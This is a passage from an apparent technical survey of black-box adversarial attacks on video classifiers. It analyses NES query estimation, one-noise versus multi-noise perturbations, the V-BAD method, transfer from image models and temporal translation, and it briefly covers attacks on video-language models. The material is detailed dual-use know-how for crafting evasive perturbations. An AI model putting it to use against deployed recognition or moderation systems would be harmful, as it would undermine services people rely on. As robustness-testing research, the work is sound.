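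Longer clips didn't need more queries either. Pixel-wise NES needed fewer queries for 64-frame Kinetics-400 clips on I3D (84,380) than for 32-frame UCF-101 clips (104,986). If I3D behaved like an average over independent frames, and the two datasets were otherwise equally hard, the longer clips should have needed about twice as many queries. The datasets surely aren't equally hard, so this doesn't refute the averaging argument, but it does suggest that the number of frames is a poor predictor of the number of queries for a network that mixes frames from its first layer.

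## How frames, motion and clip sampling complicate the estimate

A clip of 16 frames at 112 × 112 pixels has 602,112 values, the same number as a still image of 448 × 448 pixels, so the two are equally hard to attack as far as size goes. But a video's gradient also has a pattern across frames. Its values at one pixel may be related from frame to frame, and the part of the pattern that belongs to a moving object moves with it. Some frames matter more than others, and many classifiers respond to the difference between frames. A tester can save queries by guessing the pattern correctly but wastes them if the guess is wrong.

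### One noise frame or many

The simplest guess is that every frame needs the same change. Zhang and colleagues tested this by comparing two ways of drawing search directions. Multi-noise draws independent noise for each frame, while one-noise draws noise for one frame and copies it to the rest, which divides the number of unknowns by the number of frames, $T$.

They ran untargeted attacks on one video from each of 80 Kinetics-400 classes and 30 UCF-101 classes. TSN2D is their version of the frame-averaging TSN. Their ANQ counts each failed attack as 60,000 queries, so the last column is calculated to exclude them.

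| Dataset and model | Noise | ANQ | Success rate | Queries per success (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetics-400, I3D | Multi | 11,416 | 95.00% | 8,859 |
| | One | 8,258 | 96.25% | 6,242 |
| Kinetics-400, TSN2D | Multi | 15,966 | 89.87% | 11,004 |
| | One | 8,392 | 96.25% | 6,381 |
| UCF-101, I3D | Multi | 15,798 | 90.00% | 10,887 |
| | One | 22,908 | 93.33% | 20,259 |
| UCF-101, TSN2D | Multi | 30,337 | 70.00% | 17,624 |
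| | One | 16,620 | 90.00% | 11,800 |

Copying the noise nearly halved the ANQ for TSN2D on both datasets. For I3D, it cut the ANQ by 28% on Kinetics-400 but raised it by 45% on UCF-101. Failed attacks don't explain the increase, because one-noise succeeded on 28 of the 30 videos and multi-noise on 27, and the gap is wider when failures are excluded. But with only 30 videos, a few difficult ones could account for much of the gap.

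### What the average over time must hold

One-noise restricts the search to patterns that are the same in every frame, a subspace with $d/T$ dimensions. By the subspace rule, this improves the estimate only if the subspace contains more than $1/T$ of the gradient's squared length. The part of the gradient inside the subspace is the gradient's average over time, copied to every frame.

Suppose the gradients of all $T$ frames have equal length, and the cosine between two different frames averages $c$. The time average then holds this share of the energy:

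$$\rho^2 = \frac{1+(T-1)\,c}{T}$$

Using one noise pattern for all frames breaks even at $c = 0$, so even a weak positive relation between frames makes it worthwhile. With 16 frames and $c = 0.1$, the share is 15.6%, two and a half times the break-even share of 6.25%.

If a pixel's slopes over four frames are 2, 1, 2 and 1, their average of 1.5 accounts for 90% of the energy. If the slopes are 2, −1, 1 and −2, the average is zero, and one-noise can't detect any of them.

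### What the measured cosines imply

Li and colleagues measured how well each kind of noise points along the true gradient. They ran the first step of the attack on 1,000 randomly chosen videos, where the estimate rests on a single search direction and every method faces the same true gradient. Their supplement gives the average cosines for four loss functions, shown here in thousandths:

| Loss | UCF-101, multi-noise | UCF-101, one-noise | Jester, multi-noise | Jester, one-noise |
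|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Untargeted, gap between top two scores plus a margin | 1.06 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 1.06 |
| Untargeted, gap between top two scores | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Untargeted, cross-entropy | 1.01 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 1.03 |

The clips had 16 frames, but the supplement does not state the frame size or the classifier for this measurement. The multi-noise values are much closer to the 0.00103 predicted earlier for 112 × 112 frames than to the 0.00051 predicted for 224 × 224. Independent noise is equally likely to line up with any gradient, so these values should all be equal. But the lowest is 14% below 0.00103, so something else affects the measurement, perhaps curvature of the loss over the length of the probe.

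The energy share can be inferred from these values, though Li and colleagues do not report it. The one-noise subspace has 37,632 dimensions, and a gradient lying entirely inside it would have an average cosine of 0.00411 with a single direction. The measured 0.00078 for targeted attacks on UCF-101 is 19% of that, so the time average holds roughly 3.6% of the gradient's energy. The share is 2.7% to 4.3% for the other losses on UCF-101, and 4.1% to 6.6% on Jester. One-noise was therefore worse than making no assumption on UCF-101, and at best about equal on Jester.

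By the formula above, a share of 3.6% means that the gradients of different frames slightly oppose one another on average, with a mean cosine of about −0.03.

The two studies agree on the direction for UCF-101. With the plain score-gap loss, which Li and colleagues took from Zhang and colleagues, the squared cosines predict 1.8 times as many queries for one-noise, and queries per success on I3D rose 1.9 times. The closeness is surely luck, since the classifiers may differ and one sample has only 30 videos. The Jester result is harder to explain, because static noise did better there even though Jester's gestures depend more on motion than the actions in UCF-101 do, which should have made it do worse.

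### Similar frames, different gradients

Neighbouring frames usually look alike, and *Breaking Temporal Consistency* (2023) reports that an image model's features for them are highly similar. A classifier that scores each frame separately should then have similar gradients in similar frames, which would explain why one-noise worked so well on TSN2D.

In a 3D network, the gradient also depends on a frame's position in the clip. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems* (2018) tests this on C3D by attacking overlapping 16-frame clips from each UCF-101 video and comparing the perturbations that the same frame received at different positions. Moving the frame by one position reduced the correlation between its perturbations from 1 to between 0.32 and 0.47. The average correlation across all pairs of positions was 0.28.

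If frames within one clip were related that closely, the time average would contain a third of the energy and one-noise would easily outperform the alternatives. The cosines measured by Li and colleagues are far too low for that. But the C3D test compares identical content in shifted clips, whereas content moves between the frames of a single clip. The test also uses finished perturbations instead of first-step gradients.

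Motion can greatly reduce the share of the gradient's energy held by its average over frames. Suppose the gradient consists of square patches 6 pixels wide, with values unrelated to their neighbours', and the patches move with the scene as it drifts sideways by 3 pixels per frame. The gradients of adjacent frames then have a cosine of 0.5, and those of frames further apart have a cosine of zero. The average over 16 frames would hold all the energy without the drift, but holds only 12% with it, about twice the break-even share.

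Motion of this kind removes most of the advantage of one-noise, but it doesn't make one-noise worse than multi-noise. For that, the gradients in different frames must oppose one another. (Motion can cause this too if the gradient alternates in sign over short distances and the shift lines up positive values with negative ones.)

### Classifiers that respond to change

A filter that subtracts each frame from the next produces opposing gradients, because raising a pixel's value in the later frame has the opposite effect from raising it in the earlier one. Adding the same amount to both frames leaves the filter's output unchanged. If a classifier used only such differences, the gradient at every pixel would sum to zero over the clip, and one-noise would have no slope to estimate, however many queries it used. Real classifiers also use appearance, so the time average keeps some of the gradient.

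Hwang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Shuffling for Defending Deep Action Recognition Models against Adversarial Attacks*, tested the effect of static perturbations with white-box attacks. They used 1,900 Kinetics-400 videos that four 3D networks all classified correctly, and a budget of 4/255. The table shows the percentage of videos still classified correctly:

| Change to the video | I3D | SlowFast | ir-CSN | X3D |
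|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation free to vary over time | 0.3 | 2.3 | 8.3 | 1.8 |
| Same perturbation in every frame | 17.9 | 27.5 | 26.6 | 8.3 |
| Perturbation found separately for each frame | 1.0 | 5.7 | 11.8 | 2.4 |
| One attacked frame copied to all positions | 61.1 | 60.4 | 52.9 | 45.9 |
| One clean frame copied to all positions | 69.1 | 69.4 | 62.3 | 67.4 |

Static perturbations, which are the same in every frame, fooled the networks on 6 to 25 percentage points fewer videos than perturbations that could vary between frames. One-noise has the same limit because its running gradient estimate is identical in every frame, and more queries can't remove it. The limit is mild, since static perturbations still fooled every network on more than 70% of the videos. Part of the gap may come from static perturbations having fewer values to adjust, rather than from their inability to change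 over time.

The last two rows are more surprising. The networks recognised about two thirds of the videos from a single frozen frame, so they needed little motion on this dataset. Yet a perturbation that worked in its own frame lost most of its effect when the researchers copied that frame to every position. A classifier's gradient can depend strongly on position even when the classifier is fairly insensitive to frame order on clean videos. When Hwang and colleagues attacked videos made of one frozen frame, the perturbation differed markedly between positions.

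Using a static perturbation instead of one that varies between frames seems to lower the success rate more for some classes than for others. The 2018 study of C3D also trained universal perturbations, which are meant to work on any video of a class. On Jester's "sliding hand right", a single static frame succeeded 84.6% of the time and a varying perturbation 85.1%. On "shaking hand", the rates were 70.9% and 79.0%. The researchers attribute the larger gap to stronger changes over time in that gesture, which has no similar class in Jester.

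The attack in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks* (2020) is the reverse of one-noise: it shifts the colour of each whole frame by a single amount, so the perturbation varies over time but has no spatial detail. With white-box access and a separate perturbation for each video, it fooled I3D on every video. When Hwang and colleagues ran it on their own four networks, the networks still classified 29% to 37% of the videos correctly. The networks respond to colour changes over time, but the attack can also exploit a constant tint, so its success isn't due to flicker alone.

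Video transformers also seem to respond to both appearance and change over time. *Not All Layers Are Equal in Image-to-Video Transfer* (Ponbagavathi, Seibold and Roitberg, 2026) compared how each layer's output responds when a video's appearance is altered by blurring, cropping or colour changes, and when its frames are reversed, shuffled or dropped. In VideoMAE, V-JEPA 2.1, ViCLIP and InternVideo2, early layers responded relatively more to appearance, and deeper layers relatively more to order. In ViCLIP, which was trained on paired video and text, the relative response to order first fell with depth and then recovered.

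The input gradient passes through all these layers, so these results don't show how the gradient is spread over frames. The researchers also rescaled both responses within each model, so the ratio doesn't measure the absolute amount of temporal information. The study makes it unsafe to assume that a transformer's gradient is static, but it doesn't measure how much of the gradient its average over time accounts for.

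### Frames that matter more than others

Some 3D networks depend much more on certain frames than on others because of the temporal stride of their layers. In *Just One Moment*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2020) perturbed one frame at a time in 4,000 Kinetics-400 videos. The attack worked best on every fourth frame from 3 to 31 in I3D, which took 32 frames, and on every fourth frame from 1 to 29 in SlowFast.

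I3D has this pattern because its first convolution and the pooling layer after it each move two frames at a time, for a combined step of four. The convolution also weights the last of its five frames most heavily, at 0.10 on average, compared with 0.01 to 0.03 for the other four. In SlowFast, the vulnerable frames are exactly those that both pathways receive. The first layers of ir-CSN move one frame at a time, and its frames were about equally vulnerable.

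When some frames influence the classifier more than others, the cosine between the estimated and true gradients is lower. But if the attack caps the change to each pixel, this does not make it less effective, to first order. The measured slope is the sum of the contributions from all frames, and noise in a frame with no influence contributes zero, so the estimated signs in the influential frames are as accurate as they would be without the other frames. A low cosine is therefore a poor guide to the number of queries needed when two classifiers use different numbers of frames.

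Differences in vulnerability between frames matter when an attack copies the same noise across frames. In both I3D and SlowFast, a perturbation made for one vulnerable frame also worked fairly well on the other vulnerable frames, but in SlowFast it transferred poorly between adjacent frames. Repeating noise every fourth frame might therefore work better against SlowFast than repeating it in every frame, though *Just One Moment* does not test this.

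A tester can't rely on a frame ranking taken from another model. In *Boosting the Transferability of Video Adversarial Examples via Temporal Translation*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021) ranked the frames of 400 Kinetics-400 clips by importance for six networks. They used three measures of importance, including the rise in loss after blacking out a frame, and found only low correlations between the networks' rankings. Importance also depends on the video's content. *READ* (2026), which presents a method for attributing a prediction to parts of the video, reports high importance for frames where the content changes and no consistent preference for a fixed position. However, such scores explain a prediction and need not match the gradient's energy.

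### Frames the classifier never receives

A submitted video usually has more frames than the classifier samples, and the gradient for the skipped frames is exactly zero. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (2026) gives an example with Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about images and video. It samples 4 frames from a five-second, 150-frame video when set to one frame per second, 10 at two, and 20 at four. At one frame per second, the other 146 frames have no effect on the output, and the cosine over the whole file is about six times lower than over the four sampled frames. By the argument above, however, a pixel-capped attack needs no more queries.

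If the sampling later changes, the classifier may use frames that it skipped during the attack. Those frames had no influence on its output, so the attack left essentially random signs in them. Even when the clips overlap, a perturbation can lose much of its effect. In *Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems*, an ordinary universal perturbation succeeded on 84.5% of UCF-101 videos of the target class when its 16 frames lined up with the clip, and on 68.3% on average over all alignments. Static perturbations don't depend on alignment, which is one advantage of one-noise that the cosines don't reflect.

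Current video-language models commonly sample frames at fixed intervals, according to *Do Input-Level Defenses Transfer to Observation-Level Attacks on VideoLLMs?* (2026), but some systems first compare frames and discard near-duplicates. In those systems, a probe can change which frames the model receives, so the score may jump for reasons unrelated to the slope. A very small probe makes the problem worse because the estimate divides the jump by the size of the probe.

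### Random clips and averaged clips

Random clip sampling affects every antithetic pair. The two queries should differ only in the direction of the probe, but if each draws its own clip, they also differ in content. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the loss between clips of the same video, and $\Delta$ the typical difference that the probe itself makes between the two queries. For independent search directions, the squared cosine falls by a factor of

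$$1+\frac{2s^2}{\Delta^2}$$

If the loss varies by 0.02 between clips and the probe changes it by 0.004, the tester needs 51 times as many pairs to get as good an estimate as they would without the variation between clips. A larger probe helps until the curvature of the loss distorts the slope estimate. Fixing the random seed removes the problem, but only someone who controls the classifier can do that.

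Plinskiy and colleagues sample clips deterministically in VCR-Bench, so their results contain no noise from random clip sampling and don't show how many queries an attack on the same network would need with random clips. Some defences add randomness on purpose, with a similar effect on the estimate.

Averaging scores over several clips weakens the signal, as averaging over frames does, even when the sampling is fixed. If ten clips share no frames, each pixel value affects only one of the ten scores, so a pixel-capped attack needs about ten times as many queries.

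Overlap between clips reduces the number of extra queries. If every frame appears in two clips, its two contributions partly add up. If their correlation is 0.28, the average for C3D perturbations at different positions, the factor would be about eight. Query counts from attacks on a single snippet may therefore be several times too low for a service that scores a whole video.

Taking the maximum instead of the average means that only the highest-scoring frame or clip affects the result, so the gradient is zero for the others until one of them overtakes it. *FrameShield* (2025) discusses this for anomaly detectors that take a maximum over frames. Attacks on such a detector miss the other frames, so the researchers prefer to train their defence with attacks on every frame.

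### Redundancy that a tester can use

The similarity between frames can also help the attacker. If a few numbers describe most of the gradient, a long clip need not take more queries than a short one. With TSN2D, this saving can be large even when one frame of noise is simply copied across the clip. *TenAd* (2025) instead uses low-rank perturbations, which are sums of a few products of simple patterns along the video's axes. For a 16-frame clip at 112 × 112, one such product with a separate pattern for frames, height, width and colour has 243 adjustable numbers, compared with 602,112 for an unrestricted perturbation. The attack depends on whether so few numbers can describe a useful change.

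A tester could compromise between one-noise and multi-noise by using each noise frame for $b$ consecutive video frames before drawing a new one. By the formula above, this multiplies the squared cosine by $1+(b-1)c$, where $c$ is now the average cosine between frames in the same block. If gradients agree over short spans and oppose one another over longer ones, short blocks would save queries on classifiers where one-noise wastes them.

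Anyone with the classifier's weights can check this without running an attack. One backward pass gives the gradient for a video, and averaging it over blocks of $b$ frames gives the energy share to compare with $1/b$. A tester without the weights could run the same check on a surrogate model, but Wei and colleagues found low agreement between networks, so the best block length may not carry over.

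## Starting from the gradients of other models

A surrogate model's gradient can save queries even when it points the wrong way, provided that the tester uses some queries to correct it. Jiang and colleagues' V-BAD attack uses ordinary image classifiers as surrogates. It takes a pattern of pixel changes from them, divides the pattern into patches, and queries the video classifier to find a weight for each patch. A transfer attack uses the surrogate's perturbation without this correction.

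### How V-BAD builds a step

V-BAD repeats five operations until the attack succeeds or the queries run out:

1. Run each frame through three image networks trained on ImageNet (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-169). For every pixel value, compute which way to change it so that the network's internal features move towards a chosen set of features. Keep the signs and average over the three networks. Jiang and colleagues call the result a tentative perturbation.
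2. Divide each frame into an 8 × 8 grid, which gives 64 patches per frame and 2,048 in a 32-frame clip.
3. Use NES to estimate one weight per patch, with 48 queries (24 antithetic pairs).
4. Multiply each patch of the tentative perturbation by its weight. The result is the corrected direction.
5. Take a signed step against that direction and clip the video to the perturbation budget.

The chosen features come from random noise in an untargeted attack and from the matching frame of a video of the target class in a targeted attack. A random mask leaves out some of the features at each step, so the pattern varies. Running the image networks takes computation but no queries.

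The third and fourth operations estimate a projection of the true gradient $g$. Let $u_m$ be an array of the video's shape that holds the tentative perturbation inside patch $m$ and zeros elsewhere, scaled to length 1. Raising the weight of patch $m$ moves the video along $u_m$, so the loss changes at the rate $u_m \cdot g$. If the queries measured all $M$ of these slopes perfectly, the corrected direction would be

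$$\hat g=\sum_{m=1}^{M}(u_m\cdot g)\,u_m$$

The patches don't overlap, so the arrays $u_m$ are orthogonal. The sum is therefore the projection of $g$ onto the subspace they span, and no other combination of the patches comes closer to $g$.

Suppose a "video" had four pixel values in two patches, with a true gradient of (3, −1, −3, −2) and a tentative perturbation of (1, −1, 1, 1). The cosine between the two is −0.10, because the perturbation's first patch agrees with the gradient but its second opposes it more strongly. The slopes along the two patches are 2.83 and −3.54, so the weights keep the first patch's direction and reverse the second's. The corrected direction is (2, −2, −2.5, −2.5), which has a cosine of 0.94 with the gradient.

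The signed step then discards the size of each weight, so the queries only determine whether each patch gets the image models' pattern or its reverse. With 24 query pairs for 2,048 weights, the estimated weights have a cosine of about 0.11 with the true ones. If the weights follow a bell curve, the estimated sign is correct for only about 53% of the patches, but V-BAD works because it takes many such steps.

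Anyone reimplementing V-BAD should check the size of its probes. Each patch is a vector of length 1 and, at 224 × 224, covers 2,352 pixel values, so the published $\sigma$ of 0.000001 for targeted attacks would change a typical value by about 0.00000002. In the brighter half of the range, 32-bit floating-point arithmetic would round away most changes of that size. Perhaps the original code scales the patches differently than the paper describes.

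### Working backwards from the target class

A targeted V-BAD attack starts from a video of the target class, because the tester sees a class's score only when that class ranks first. The limit on how far each pixel may differ from the original video starts at 1, which allows any pixel value, and shrinks to 0.05.

In each round, the attack estimates a direction, reduces the budget slightly, takes a step, and clips the result to the smaller budget. If the target class still ranks first, the attack keeps both the new video and the smaller budget. Otherwise it tries the same step under the old budget, and discards the step if the target class still doesn't rank first. The attack halves the step size when the target class no longer ranks first after more than half of the attempts. After failing to shrink the budget 100 times, it also halves the amount by which it reduces the budget.

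Some probes push the target class out of first place, so they return no usable score. V-BAD assigns these probes the worst loss, which steers the estimate away from them.

### What each part contributes

Jiang and colleagues varied one part of V-BAD at a time on 20 UCF-101 videos, each from a different class. Their averages leave out failed attacks, so the averages in the last column count each failure as 300,000 queries, the maximum allowed.

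| Variant | Average queries, successes only | Success rate | Average including failures (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full V-BAD (three image models) | 49,797 | 100% | 49,797 |
| One image model (ResNet-50) | 57,361 | 100% | 57,361 |
| Random signs in every patch | 107,499 | 95% | 117,124 |
| Static: the value 1 in every patch | 51,786 | 70% | 126,250 |
| Patches of randomly scattered pixels | 77,881 | 100% | 77,881 |
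| Finite differences in place of NES | 61,585 | 70% | 133,110 |

When failures are counted, the static start is the worst of the four starts because it failed on 6 of the 20 videos, although its published average is almost as good as that of the three image models. The gap between one image model and three is too small to mean much with 20 videos.

The static start probably fails because its grid and values never change, so every step searches the same 2,048 dimensions. Jiang and colleagues likewise suggest that it gets stuck because it has no other directions to explore. This is supported by one of their baselines, which also fills its patches with ones but assigns pixels to patches at random at every step. It succeeded on 96% of UCF-101 videos against I3D. The image models' pattern changes too, because V-BAD recomputes it for each new video with a new mask.

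Compact patches needed 36% fewer queries than scattered ones. A patch is useful if the image models' gradient signs are mostly right or mostly wrong inside it, since one weight can keep or flip them all. The signs of neighbouring pixels tend to be right or wrong together. A scattered patch mixes regions of both kinds, so their slopes largely cancel.

Finite differences needs a query for every patch, so Jiang and colleagues had to adjust the number of patches for this variant to keep the number of queries per step similar. The variant then failed as often as the static start.

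The main experiments compare V-BAD with pixel-wise NES on one video per class. Each cell gives the average number of queries for successful attacks and the success rate.

| Target and dataset | V-BAD, targeted | Pixel-wise NES, targeted | V-BAD, untargeted | Pixel-wise NES, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D, UCF-101 | 60,687 (98.0%) | 104,986 (96.0%) | 3,642 (100%) | 11,571 (98.0%) |
| I3D, HMDB-51 | 34,260 (96.8%) | 62,744 (96.8%) | 1,152 (100%) | 4,162 (100%) |
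| I3D, Kinetics-400 | 54,528 (100%) | 84,380 (97.0%) | 1,012 (100%) | 3,167 (100%) |
| CNN+LSTM, UCF-101 | 84,294 (93.1%) | 159,723 (60.4%) | 784 (100%) | 12,628 (100%) |
| CNN+LSTM, HMDB-51 | 44,944 (98.0%) | 72,697 (90.2%) | 197 (100%) | 1,013 (100%) |
| CNN+LSTM, Kinetics-400 | 70,897 (97.0%) | 117,368 (85.0%) | 293 (100%) | 1,480 (100%) |

V-BAD needed fewer queries in every row. In untargeted attacks, it used about a third as many as pixel-wise NES against I3D, and between a fifth and a sixteenth as many against CNN+LSTM. CNN+LSTM runs an ImageNet-trained ResNet-101 on each frame before its recurrent layer, so its gradient is similar to those of V-BAD's image models. On HMDB-51, V-BAD succeeded against CNN+LSTM in about four steps on average.

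Targeted attacks gained less, needing 1.5 to 1.9 times fewer queries for both networks. These averages understate the gain for CNN+LSTM on UCF-101, where pixel-wise NES failed on 40% of the videos.

### Why a start with a negative cosine still helps

Jiang and colleagues also measured the cosine between their perturbations and the true gradient on 50 UCF-101 videos. The tentative perturbation from the image models had an average cosine of −0.00027, so on average it pointed very slightly away from the gradient. After the correction, the average was 0.00466. They say the negative value is the opposite of what they designed for, and suggest that image and video models may differ greatly.

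The negative cosine is very small, though. A random direction in a clip of this size typically has a cosine of about ±0.00046 with the gradient. More importantly, the cosine over the whole clip is the wrong measure of a starting direction, because patches that agree with the gradient cancel patches that oppose it, and V-BAD can use both. A starting direction only has to contain patches that hold a large share of the gradient, whatever their signs.

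The subspace rule gives an estimate of that share. The calculation is not in the paper, and it again assumes frames of 224 × 224. With $n$ = 24 pairs and $M$ = 2,048 patches, the measured cosine implies that the patches hold this share $\rho$ of the gradient's length:

$$\rho \approx \frac{0.00466}{\sqrt{24/2{,}048}} \approx 0.043$$

For a random subspace with $M = 2{,}048$ of the clip's $d = 4{,}816{,}896$ dimensions, the cosine similarity between the gradient and its projection onto the subspace would be about $\sqrt{M/d} \approx 0.021$. V-BAD's patches give about twice that, but they capture only about 0.2% of the gradient's squared length.

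Comparing V-BAD with the pixel-wise baseline gives nearly the same answer and doesn't require the frame size. Pixel-wise NES reached a cosine of 0.00303 with 48 pairs, so it should reach about 0.00214 with 24. V-BAD's cosine of 0.00466 is 2.2 times that.

The image models don't account for all of this advantage. The baseline with ones in scattered patches reached 0.00348, which is 1.6 times chance if it also used 24 pairs. It may beat chance because it can brighten or darken whole frames, which video networks respond to. That leaves a factor of about 1.3 for the image models and the compact patches together.

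Against I3D on UCF-101, V-BAD needed 3.2 times fewer queries than pixel-wise NES in untargeted attacks and 1.7 times fewer in targeted ones. If the number of queries fell in proportion to the squared cosine, V-BAD would need 4.7 times fewer. The measured cosine is at best a rough predictor of the reduction in queries, especially for targeted attacks, where each step is limited because the target class must stay in first place.

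### Transfer from image models

Attacks made with image models can also fool video classifiers without any queries. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Cross-Modal Transferable Adversarial Attacks from Images to Videos* with the image-to-video (I2V) attack. It alters each frame separately to minimise the cosine similarity between an image network's intermediate-layer responses to the original and altered frames. The attack uses 60 rounds of optimisation and needs neither a label nor a video model.

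The idea depends on image and video networks having similar features. Wei and colleagues compared intermediate features averaged over 400 Kinetics-400 videos and found them somewhat similar. This is fairly weak evidence, because they chose the layers that gave the highest similarity.

The success rates are stronger evidence. The targets were six 3D networks: two sizes each of SlowFast, the temporal pyramid network (TPN) and the non-local network (NL), which is I3D with added attention-like layers. The perturbation budget was 16/255 (about 0.063). The table shows success rates averaged over the six targets. The averages for single image models are calculated from the rates for each target.

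| Image model | UCF-101 | Kinetics-400 |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 35.8% | 55.3% |
| SqueezeNet | 38.6% | 54.3% |
| AlexNet | 42.7% | 58.2% |
| ResNet-101 | 62.0% | 75.0% |
| All four together | 65.7% | 77.9% |

ResNet-101 alone did nearly as well as all four models together, and 17 to 26 percentage points better than the other three did individually. All six targets are built on 3D versions of ResNet-50 or ResNet-101, so they share much of the surrogate's design. The other rows may be a better guide for a target from another family, such as a video transformer.

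### Overfitting to one model's timing

A perturbation made on a video surrogate can have little effect on the target, even though both networks respond to motion. Wei and colleagues found in their work on temporal translation that video networks differ in which frames they rely on, so a perturbation can fit the surrogate's timing too closely to work on another network.

Against image classifiers, attacks that take many steps on the surrogate usually transfer better than attacks that take one. On video, the temporal translation paper found that most methods transfer better with a single step. The extra steps make the perturbation stronger against the surrogate but also fit it to details of the surrogate that the target doesn't share.

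Temporal translation is meant to remove those details by shifting the clip in time. The attack makes 15 versions of the clip, shifted by up to seven frames in either direction, with frames wrapping around at the ends. It computes the surrogate's gradient for each version, shifts the gradients back to line up with the original clip, and averages them, giving smaller shifts more weight. The parts of the gradient that depend on a frame's exact position tend to cancel, while the parts that depend on its content remain.

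Wei and colleagues tested temporal translation with three surrogates and a perturbation budget of 16/255. For a ten-step attack with momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, it raised the average success rate from 40.60% to 63.50% on Kinetics-400 and from 33.58% to 44.80% on UCF-101. A one-step attack that already averaged over small sideways shifts of the picture improved less, from 54.38% to 63.22% on Kinetics-400 and from 45.96% to 52.48% on UCF-101. With temporal translation, each step needs 15 gradient computations on the surrogate instead of one.

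With NL-101 as the surrogate, moving frames to random positions instead of neighbouring ones lowered the success rate from 65.56% to 58.06% in the one-step attack and from 43.37% to 23.25% in the ten-step attack. Random shifts destroy the motion in the clip, so the surrogate's gradients probably contain little information about how a network processes an intact video.

Image models have no temporal patterns for an attack to overfit, which may explain why I2V did so well. Temporal translation's headline average success rates were 61.56% on Kinetics-400 and 48.60% on UCF-101, compared with 77.88% and 65.68% for I2V with four image models. Both attacks used the same budget and targeted the same three kinds of model, but their averages cover different combinations of surrogate and target.

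TPN-101 is an exception to this pattern. On Kinetics-400, attacks made on it transferred better than I2V did. The I2V paper suggests that TPN-101 captures motion well, so the attacks disrupted motion that image models miss. In the temporal translation paper, however, TPN-101 gained the least of the surrogates from shifting, and Wei and colleagues concluded that it is less sensitive to temporal patterns. If so, its perturbations may transfer well because they depend little on timing. Neither paper tests the two explanations against each other.

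### Newer transfer attacks

Recent papers mostly try to reduce this dependence on the surrogate, but they differ on how. *Breaking Temporal Consistency* uses image models to make neighbouring frames' features less alike. Li, Ni and Pang (2025), in *Temporal Consistency Constrained Transferable Adversarial Attacks with Background Mixup for Action Recognition*, argue against this because it may push neighbouring frames in opposite directions. Their attack, BMTC, adds a loss that aligns the gradients of neighbouring frames. It also blends each frame with a background from another class, at a weight of 20%, so that the perturbation depends less on the surrogate's boundaries between classes.

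Both papers report better transfer than earlier methods, although they treat neighbouring frames in opposite ways. An independent comparison would help show which approach transfers better. Plinskiy and colleagues include BMTC in VCR-Bench, but they report success rates for attacks adapted to each target, which don't measure transfer.

A surrogate is more useful when the target was built from it. Many current video systems start from a public foundation model, which the developer either fine-tunes or keeps fixed while training a new output layer. In *From Pretrain to Pain*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) attack such systems using only the public model, and evaluate the method on 24 video tasks. They write the gradient as a product with one factor per layer. Every factor may differ from the public model's if the developer fine-tuned the whole network, but only the new output layer's factor differs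 if the developer kept the public model fixed.

In theory, the second case would also make queries far more efficient. According to Lu and colleagues, the public model VideoMAE-base outputs 768 numbers per frame. If a fixed model of that kind passed only those numbers to the output layer for 16 frames, the target's gradient would lie entirely in a known subspace of at most 12,288 dimensions. By the subspace rule, 24 pairs could then reach a cosine of about 0.044, more than nine times V-BAD's. This cosine is calculated, and Lu and colleagues' attack uses no queries.

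*FeatureFool* (Tang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports success rates of 70% to 74% against C3D and I3D with zero queries, on 100 test videos from each of three datasets.

Other work attacks models that describe a video in words. *Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Video-based MLLMs* (2025) reports the same overfitting to a surrogate's video features and uses an image-based language model as the surrogate instead. In *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models*, Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali (2026) report success rates of 71% against Video-LLaVA-7B and 84.2% against Qwen2.5-VL-7B on driving videos. They measure success by how few words the model's answers before and after the attack have in common, so a reworded but correct answer could count as a success, and the rates aren't comparable with those for classifiers.

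### When to use transfer, queries or both

Transfer makes sense when the tester can send few queries or none. If a transferred perturbation fools the target, the target is vulnerable, but a failure may only mean that the surrogate was a poor match. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) tested transfer among 60 image detectors, using 3,540 pairs of surrogate and target per attack. Transfer increased when the surrogate and target shared a network design or training data, and a low success rate from one surrogate could hide weaknesses that other surrogates exposed.

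A well-chosen surrogate can instead produce high success rates that overestimate how well an attack transfers in general, as *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found, also on images. A tester should therefore use several surrogates and report the result for each, along with the share of videos for which at least one of them produced a successful attack.

A few queries can improve a transfer attack considerably, even if the target returns only a label. *Query Efficient Cross-Dataset Transferable Black-Box Attack on Action Recognition* (Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues, 2022) used a surrogate trained on UCF-101 to attack targets trained on Kinetics-400, with a perturbation budget of only 4/255. For each query, the attack picks a new direction in the surrogate's feature space, orthogonal to all the earlier ones. It then takes one signed step to push the video's features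 away from that direction and checks whether the target's label has changed.

| Target dataset | 1 query | 10 queries | 100 queries | 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetics-400 | 17.1% | 29.1% | 32.8% | 34.7% |
| Something-Something V2 | 2.8% | 9.1% | 13.3% | 15.6% |

These are deception rates, which count only the videos that the target classified correctly before the attack. Gupta and colleagues also report a 50.1% "attack success rate" for one query on Kinetics-400, but that figure includes the roughly 40% of videos that the target already misclassified.

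On Kinetics-400, most of the attack's success with a thousand queries came within the first ten. Each query only tests one more guess from the surrogate, and further guesses soon stop providing new ways to fool the target. The attack was also much weaker against video transformers. With 100 queries, it fooled two of them on 13.5% and 9.4% of videos, compared with 27% to 35% for four convolutional networks.

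For an untargeted attack with scores available, it makes sense to try a handful of transferred perturbations first, then run a query attack on the videos where they fail. Suppose ten transferred perturbations fool the target on 60% of videos, and the query attack takes 4,000 queries per video. Trying the ten first would reduce the average to about 1,610 queries. The real saving would probably be smaller, since the videos where transfer fails are likely to need more queries than average. If transfer fails completely, the tester has used only ten extra queries per video.

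Targeted attacks depend much more on queries than untargeted ones. The success rates above for transfer between classifiers are all for untargeted attacks, so they are little evidence of whether a perturbation can make a different network predict one chosen class. V-BAD's targeted results show that starting from an image model's gradients still helps.

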